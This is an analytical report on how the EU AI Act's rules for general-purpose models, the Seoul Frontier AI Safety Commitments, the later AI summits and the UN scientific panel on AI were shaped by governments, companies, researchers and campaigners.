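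In October, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, explored a system of tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable models. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 17 October, suggested a new AI Office in the Commission and raised the possibility of funding its extra staff through levies on these models. Microsoft seems to have known about the tiers in advance, since its position paper of 13 October, dated four days before the approach became public, asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable category. Google asked them to reject the tier for advanced models.

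On 7 November Spain proposed that the Commission alone should enforce certain foundation-model duties and be able to demand access to the models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). France and Germany objected. They wanted the law to address the risks of particular AI systems rather than the underlying models, as Agence Europe's *AI Act co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting after the governments' representatives opposed any rules for foundation models.

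On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of "untested norms", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023). Under the proposal, described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish a technical data sheet for each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines, and authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. The three governments cited the G7's AI principles as a basis.

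France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law. A blocking minority in the Council normally requires at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three have almost half. The Parliament was also under time pressure, because European elections were due in June 2024 and a failure to agree could have postponed or killed the Act.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

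Campaigners trace the joint paper to lobbying by Mistral AI, a French start-up that was only a few months old, and Aleph Alpha, a German one that raised about 500 million dollars in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), drawing on work by the watchdogs Observatoire des Multinationales and LobbyControl, argues that this lobbying "tipped the scales".

Most of the French evidence concerns Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, who became a co-founding adviser to Mistral and its main lobbyist. As a minister in 2022, he said Europe needed more AI regulation, even if that meant a different framework from America's. In 2023 he called the Parliament's foundation-model provisions counterproductive and helped organise an open letter against them that 150 European companies signed. He also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI with Arthur Mensch, Mistral's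 chief executive.

Mistral representatives dined with President Macron at the Élysée, together with Stanislas Polu, the founder of another start-up, Dust. Polu wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state act on it the next. He did not say there that the action concerned the AI Act.

The joint paper's wording is closer to that of lobbying in Germany. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with the chancellor, ministers or state secretaries, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, which is also the joint paper's position.

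Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same argument before Aleph Alpha did, Microsoft to the Commission in March 2023 and OpenAI before it released ChatGPT. The argument also fitted the Commission's original design for the Act. Both governments had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry. In April 2023, an internal memo in the German economy ministry advised raising the ministry's profile in AI because of the media attention.

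Some evidence also supports the campaigners. In December 2022, France and Germany joined a unanimous Council position that placed some duties on general-purpose systems, but by November 2023 they opposed rules for the models. In between, Mistral was founded and Aleph Alpha attracted its large investment, so both governments had more to lose from such rules. The start-ups probably influenced them more than the American firms did, if only because a minister could defend Mistral as a national interest. It's less likely that either government needed a start-up to supply the argument against the rules.

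The companies were content with the result. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said that late changes had significantly improved it. Mensch still objected to any disclosure that would reveal trade secrets.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying on the Act. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap made this a reasonable question, but Mistral also had plenty of its own reasons to oppose the rules.

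### Counter-proposals and the final deal

Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups publicly supported Spain's approach. They argued that developers should carry the main duties, partly to protect the smaller European firms that build on their models. On 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern. Amnesty International also urged the three governments not to compromise the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Members of the Parliament suggested sorting models by criteria that officials could update as the technology changed, and excluding models used in basic research.

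By then the Commission had circulated a compromise, which Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* describes as keeping the tiers but weakening the regulation overall. At a technical meeting on 27 November, Spain said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reported that France was still the firmest opponent when ambassadors met shortly before the last trilogue, while other governments were somewhat more flexible.

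The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks. Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Openly released models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can update the threshold, much as the Parliament's negotiators had wanted.

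France, Germany and Italy lost their main demand, since the duties are in the law and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But they got much of the rest, because the Act relies on a code for the details, has a European office to oversee it, and delayed the fines until August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

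The companies also gained from the threshold, which kept the Act's upper tier narrow at first. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold, whereas The Future Society, a research organisation, had estimated that the strictest tier under discussion in October would cover about ten providers. Developers have since trained many larger models.

### How independent experts wrote the code

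In November 2023 Benifei said that negotiators could break the deadlock by leaving the matter to a later body, but that delegating was "not the desired scenario". The Act still delegated much of it. Providers can show that they comply with the law by following the code, and those that decline to sign it must show compliance in another way.

The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the code in September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants, including developers, other companies, academics and civil society groups. It appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the group on technical mitigation. Participants commented on three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March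 2025, and the chairs delivered the final text on 10 July 2025. Researchers thus had a more direct role than in Strasbourg, where governments negotiated the articles.

Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the Commission justified by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. The Act makes a similar distinction. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up codes, whereas civil society, academia and others "may support the process".

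Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that Meta, in a confidential paper in early 2025, called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to European innovation. The workshops had a practical justification, because the chairs needed to know how developers test their models and what a measure would cost them. But that doesn't explain why outside evaluators or civil society experts should not have had comparable time with the chairs.

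### External evaluation in successive drafts

In an external evaluation, people outside the company test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Safety researchers and campaigners have long asked for such evaluations because developers have an interest in favourable results. The table traces this proposal from the Parliament's text to the code.

| Date | Text | Who would check the model |
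|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | The provider, with methods such as "the involvement of independent experts" |
| August 2023 | Edits suggested by the US government | Experts who are "sufficiently" but not necessarily fully independent |
| September 2023 | Microsoft's paper to EU governments | No "references to independent experts" |
| October 2023 | Tiers under discussion | Independent auditors, for the most capable models |
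| 7 November 2023 | Spain's proposal | Testers who try to make the model fail, possibly internal ones |
| 18 November 2023 | Joint paper of France, Germany and Italy | The developer, which publishes a data sheet |
| 2024 | Adopted Act | The provider, through "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the code | External assessors before release, unless the model is sufficiently safe |
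| July 2025 | Final code | Independent external evaluators, with two exceptions |

Microsoft and the three governments had largely succeeded by the time the Act passed. The Act's article on systemic risk requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act mentions "independent external" testing only in a recital, introductory text that helps to interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. A company could therefore read the Act as letting its own staff do all the testing.

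The experts brought back external evaluation. The final code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory is exempt if it searched early for suitable evaluators and could not find any, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

Both exceptions leave some room for abuse, because the company makes the first judgement about whether its new model is similarly safe and also chooses the evaluators. But the AI Office can ask for its reasons, and a signatory must now arrange outside testing unless it can justify an exception. The Act alone did not create that requirement. It helped that the chairs did not need a government to sponsor the measure and that the law they were working from already mentioned external testing.

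Researchers who worry about the most capable models fared better in the code of practice than groups whose priority was preventing discrimination. An earlier draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers must assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. The final code requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

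### Who signed

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which Meta must still obey. External evaluation became part of expected practice for most leading Western developers, but because the code is voluntary, a company that disliked this measure could decline to sign and try to satisfy the Commission some other way.

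The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish their summaries of training content, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The Commission could not fine providers until August 2026, so in late 2026 there was hardly any enforcement record by which to judge the code.

Some cooperation goes beyond the code. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its compliance with the Act and described giving European cyber agencies access to its most advanced cyber models, which it presents as help with defence. This access isn't a substitute for independent evaluation, because OpenAI sets the terms.

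### The standards committee

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are also brief. The Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into technical standards through a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. A standard might specify how a company should measure the accuracy of software that ranks job applicants. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably prefer it to proving compliance some other way.

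Experts join the JTC 21 committee mainly through national standards bodies, and many of them work for companies. An employee of a company that must follow the standard can therefore help draft it. This gives companies a more direct role than they had in the code of practice, where they could comment but independent chairs decided the wording.

A participant in technology standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that the editor and main reviewer of an AI standard may work for a large technology company or be a consultant it has paid. According to the participant, consultants do not have to name their clients, so a company with one employee in a group might also have six or seven consultants there. If that is right, even a complete membership list would understate the companies' presence.

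The same participant said that the work takes hours every week and that most NGOs lack the time and money. Civil society representatives also mentioned financial constraints and technical barriers in *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a student study based on six interviews about the Act and the Council of Europe treaty. The participant predicted that the AI standards would come nowhere near the spirit of the Act. This was one anonymous person's forecast, made well before the committee had finished, and strict confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to check.

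EU law lets a few European organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests take part in the standards committee with public funding and propose changes to a draft. But the national standards bodies hold the formal vote, so an NGO that wants a safety requirement in a standard has to persuade the experts and national bodies that decide on it.

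## The Seoul commitments and the AI summits

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made their own voluntary promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and to stop if it couldn't bring the risk below that level. With the EU's code, companies could only comment on the text and then decide whether to sign it.

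The idea took about eight months to get from the websites of a research group and an AI developer into an international text, while the Council of Europe's convention took more than four years.

### How the idea reached the British government

METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023, under its earlier name ARC Evals, it proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Scaling here means making models more capable. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy has five parts:

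- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue
- the protective measures that the developer needs
- tests that catch dangerous abilities early
- a readiness to pause if protections fall behind
- ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word

Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting this help, or else not deploy the model, even internally. It would also need security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. Without that security, it should not develop further models with the same ability.

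People who disagree about the danger can all accept such a policy, because it restricts a developer only if tests find the dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) later made the same argument. But the policy depends on good tests, and METR warned that no one yet knew whether tests could reliably catch the warning signs without frequent false alarms.

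METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with many of the ideas. Anthropic had published its own policy on 19 September, a week before METR's page appeared. The order of publication doesn't establish who had the idea first, because METR had already been consulting several parties.

Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its models of the time at level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but offer little practical help beyond what a search engine provides. Level 3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its most notable commitment as a promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't meet the safety procedures for a model's level.

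The British government was then preparing the first AI summit, which it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In September, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). METR's page, last edited on 26 October, lists a speech by Donelan among the discussions of responsible scaling, so the idea had reached her before the summit.

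The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on the same day that the companies published their policies. The paper described nine practices, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Many leading companies had already promised six of the nine in July 2023, but not responsible capability scaling. The government stressed that the paper was not official policy and that companies were best placed to judge which practices suited them.

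The officials said they had worked with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society, but didn't name them. Christiano was on the expert panel that reviewed a separate Bletchley paper about the risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). So he had some contact with the summit's organisers, but this doesn't show that he wrote any of the paper on safety practices.

### What changed on the way to Seoul

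The table compares the 2023 proposals with the May 2024 commitments, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Element | METR, September 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Specific observations that show it is unsafe to continue | Testable, so that observers with the same information would agree | Each company sets its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
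| Stopping | Pause until protections improve | Prepare to pause | Do not develop or deploy a model "at all" if the company can't keep risks below the threshold |
| Informing governments | Tell them if the company continues despite the danger | Notify them when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment | Share details that are too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate" |
| Outside checks | Let others verify and criticise | External verification, such as independent audits | Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part |
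| Changing the policy | No rushed or opaque changes | Refine thresholds periodically | Change the approach if needed, and publish the reasons |

The Seoul commitments kept the central idea and made the promise to stop firmer than in the British paper. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired one of the working groups on the EU's code, particularly welcomed this promise. But it applies only "in the extreme", and each company decides which risks count as intolerable.

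The British paper's requirements on notification and verification became much weaker in the Seoul commitments. A company that reaches a threshold doesn't have to tell its government, and it can meet the commitment on outside involvement by stating that it involves no outsiders.

Under the Seoul text, companies also had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. Their thresholds should align with any relevant agreements between governments that their home government has joined. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). If governments agree on such thresholds, the companies have already said that theirs should match.

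METR's proposal had contained an exception that is missing from the Seoul text. It would let a developer keep scaling in some circumstances if its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including pressing hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

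### Signatories and drafters

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The British government added more organisations in February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

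No government signed the companies' text. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a separate statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

It is not clear who wrote the commitments. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), says that the two governments "secured" them. It also quotes South Korea's minister as saying that companies "established" them in collaboration with the governments. Press releases are weak evidence of authorship, and both descriptions are consistent with a joint draft.

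Much of the text of the Seoul commitments follows the British paper of October 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies of this kind. Signing therefore required little change from these three companies, and it committed their competitors to something similar. It also gave the British government a result to announce at a summit it co-hosted. Officials and company staff probably worked out the wording together, using ideas from researchers.

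The announcement mostly presents civil society groups and researchers as supporters. It quotes approving statements from METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. These groups specialise in AI safety and governance, and none is a human-rights or digital-rights campaign. The announcement doesn't mention any public consultation on the wording.

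Some supporters wanted more than a voluntary text. Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments. METR had said in 2023 that voluntary promises would not contain the risks and that it did not intend its proposal as a substitute for regulation.

When a reporter asked the British technology ministry about mandatory rules, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). There was already some reason to doubt that developers would keep voluntary commitments. Four had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

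### What the companies published

The deadline had an effect. Three companies had detailed policies before Seoul, and METR (2025) examined nine more in March 2025, just after the Paris summit, bringing the total to twelve. These may not all be among the original 16 signatories, because other organisations had joined by then. IBM and Samsung had also published documents that METR called similar but did not count. Samsung's covers AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

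At least two of the original signatories missed the deadline by more than a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Z.ai, as Zhipu is now known, still had no published framework in mid-2026. Z.ai's chief executive had by then signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mistral has signed the EU's code, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

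A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

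Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, although the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Most also made no firm commitment on major decisions such as a pause, using phrases like "may consider". A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to immature science.

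These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company that is careful in practice but writes little down would score badly. Older industries also had decades of accidents to learn from.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on a wider range of safety practices, using a panel of seven outside experts. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its criteria reflect its priorities. The table shows the grades from July 2026.

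| Company | Signed in Seoul | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Z.ai and Mistral, the two signatories without a published framework, received the same grades on that measure as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, respectively, the two companies that never signed. The companies with the best grades had mostly written their policies before Seoul, so they might have done as well without the summit. The commitments probably made the most difference to companies with middling grades, such as Meta, which had no comparable policy beforehand.

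Some of the Seoul commitments have since become law. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This makes breaking a promise riskier for companies, but may also encourage them to promise less.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, one of more than half a dozen revisions since 2023 listed in METR's *Published company policies*. The new version removed the promise to pause development whenever safeguards fell short. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

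The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Several companies had already begun to measure risk relative to their competitors by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues warned that this could lower standards across the industry, since each company can point to another that accepts more risk.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the most capable models will come from developers that worry less about safety. METR accepted this in 2023, so its proposal had an exception for dangerous competition. But that exception was meant as a last resort, and a developer using it had to admit the danger to its staff, its board and the authorities. A policy that lets a company continue whenever a rival is close behind would apply much more often, because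 the leading developers are usually close to one another.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework but wanted it to restore the pledge. They complained of a "moving goalpost" and said such changes had undermined safety frameworks generally.

It's hard to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment, and no one has the authority to settle the question. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. They also reserved the right to change their approach to any of the text's eight paragraphs, including the one with this promise, as long as they published their reasons. A company could argue that this lets it revise the promise itself. A critic could answer that only the methods may change, since the text still requires companies to manage risks effectively.

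By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would pause or slow down only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Companies had promised in Seoul to stop individually, but a pause on these terms would almost certainly need an agreement between governments.

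### Safety at the Paris and New Delhi summits

The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host largely sets its own agenda. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

*In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) reports that the Paris declaration emphasised human rights and sustainability. Britain and the United States refused to endorse it. Britain had hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, so the commitments had lost their main government sponsor at the meeting where companies were due to present their frameworks. Donald Trump had returned to office a few weeks earlier, and *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a mood of deregulation and hostility to safety concerns.

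More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Its priorities were wider access to AI resources, innovation suited to local needs, and resilient AI industries. It called for "industry-led voluntary measures" but included no way to track whether companies or governments keep their promises. A voluntary text is easier to sign, so the wide support is not evidence of agreement on safety.

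The programme had a similar emphasis. Anzabi cites a keyword analysis from before the summit, in which "innovation", "growth", "efficiency" and "productivity" dominated. "Human rights", "accountability" and "surveillance" were largely absent from the titles of high-level sessions. Titles are a rough measure of what speakers discussed. The analysis is also more informative about rights than about the dangers of frontier models, which the Seoul commitments addressed.

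Alanoca and Okolo see the New Delhi summit as a continuation of the Paris summit, with both moving from safety and governance towards innovation and national AI champions. They also say that industry set much of the tone, but they show only that technology executives were prominent, not that companies wrote the declaration. India, like many other countries that depend on foreign AI systems, had its own reasons to emphasise access and investment.

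### Whether wider participation changed anything

The Indian organisers can argue that they opened up what had been a small and mostly Western event. They recorded 600,000 participants, compared with a little over 1,000 in Paris and about 100 at Bletchley. New Delhi was the first of these summits in a developing country and the first that people could attend without an invitation. The government also set up working groups and expert groups beforehand and included civil society sessions in the main programme. One side event brought together more than 400 experts from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

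The attendance figures are not really comparable, because the Indian one counts visitors to a public event. Still, researchers and campaigners from poorer countries had more opportunities to take part than before. Hickok and colleagues, who helped organise that side event and are among the summit's critics, accept this. They credit wider participation with bringing equity, inclusion and national control over AI into the summits' discussions, and the New Delhi declaration reflects some of these themes.

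They object that participants had no clear way to affect the decisions. Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included non-state actors, but their impact varied and access to the main summit was restricted. In New Delhi, the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Alanoca and Okolo report the same exclusion and add that the summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

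The critics are more persuasive about influence on the text. Neither the working groups nor the attendance figures show that an outside proposal changed a sentence of the declaration, and civil society groups would have been least likely to choose the lack of tracking. But more open drafting would not necessarily have produced stronger rules for frontier models. The Seoul commitments came from an invitation-only summit, where a few researchers and companies had a proposal ready and the host government wanted one. Many of the groups that gained access in New Delhi had other priorities.

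Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Hickok and colleagues want a permanent coordinating body, a standard procedure for handling outside proposals, and regular checks on earlier promises. They also hope to influence the UN's separate dialogue on AI governance. Regular checks would probably help the Seoul commitments most, since outside groups such as METR and SaferAI have had to do much of this checking with no right to see companies' private information.

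## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

All 193 members of the United Nations have a seat and a vote in its General Assembly, whereas the host of an AI summit decides whom to invite. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess research on the technology. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, civil society groups and researchers.

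Researchers had wanted a panel like this for years, so it is a good example of an outside proposal that succeeded. The Dialogue began with an open consultation, so we can compare what people asked for with what the organisers published.

### From research papers to a UN commitment

The model for the UN scientific panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts assess published research and governments approve the summary line by line. In 2018 Canada and France announced an AI version, which became the Global Partnership on AI, a body outside the UN. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford political scientist Robert Trager, proposed a commission to build scientific agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google,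 and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, also called for an AI equivalent of the climate panel.

That same month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up an advisory body on AI with about 40 members. Its co-chairs were James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government official, and its members included academics and employees of Microsoft and OpenAI. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, had been a member of the advisory body.

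This gave researchers and company employees a way to put the idea into a UN document without finding a government to sponsor it. The document did not commit anyone to act, but governments promised to establish both a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The advisory body's final report came out only days before the Compact, so its influence must have come mostly from its interim report of December 2023 and from its members' contacts with delegations.

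The climate panel was an obvious precedent for a UN scientific panel on AI, and several groups thought of the idea at about the same time, so no single paper deserves the credit. Few governments or companies had reason to oppose the proposal, because a body that only describes the evidence would require little of them. The Global Digital Compact left the harder questions of who would sit on the panel and whom it would answer to for later.

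### What changed between the zero draft and the resolution

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details. The UN also invited written comments, and the researchers who replied included Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, in their *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (2025).

The zero draft of 19 March 2025 proposed a panel with two tiers. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people, who would serve in a personal capacity, and the Secretary-General would appoint an expert committee of 20. The experts would choose the research topics, set up working groups and oversee everything the panel published.

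Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to this draft point by point in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They wanted to replace the advisory committee with a council of 40 governments, which would approve the choice of experts and the annual report. Any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. They thought the climate panel's consensus process was too slow for a yearly report on AI.

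| Element | Zero draft, March 2025 | Oxford proposal, April 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Advisory committee of 40 people; expert committee of 20 | Council of 40 governments; committee of 15 to 20 experts | One panel of 40 experts |
| Who chooses the experts | Secretary-General | Secretary-General proposes, council approves | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
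| Subject | "Opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | The same, with four named working groups | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
| People with industry ties | Must disclose their interests | Barred from the expert committee; up to three in each working group | Not barred |
| Government approval of reports | None proposed | By two-thirds, if consensus fails | No procedure set out |

The panel's final mandate leaves out the word "capabilities", but this has made little difference in practice because the panel went on to report on capabilities anyway. Safety researchers might still regret the omission, since most of their warnings rest on estimates of what models will soon be able to do. Two other limits matter more. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, so it depends on what developers and outside testers publish, and its mandate covers only non-military AI.

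Most of the disagreement in the negotiations was about the panel's independence. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a light supervisory role and more say in nominating experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments could influence the panel. Both sides agreed that the panel should be protected from large technology companies. They also wanted to limit UN staff to administrative support, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money.

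Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the AI panel should make its rules of procedure. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must decide for themselves how to handle conflicts of interest and approve reports, whereas a plenary of member states decides this for the climate and biodiversity panels.

Oweke's account gives only one side of the negotiations, but the speeches on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, are consistent with it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up their core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

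The researchers' general idea therefore did much better than their detailed advice. The resolution did not create the council of governments, the four working groups, or the two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society, that Morse and colleagues had proposed. The panel does present its annual report to the Dialogue, as they wanted, but the zero draft already provided for that. Their council of governments probably had little chance, because it would have given governments more control than developed countries were willing to accept.

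### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel through an open call, and an independent review narrowed the field, according to a UN statement that IT-Online published. The General Assembly then appointed the 40 people on the Secretary-General's list. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

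All members serve in a personal capacity, but Oweke counts four whose main job is at a large American technology company. Morse and colleagues would have kept these four off the main committee. They proposed instead giving companies an advisory role and a few places in the working groups, arguing that nobody else knows as much about the capabilities and risks of current models.

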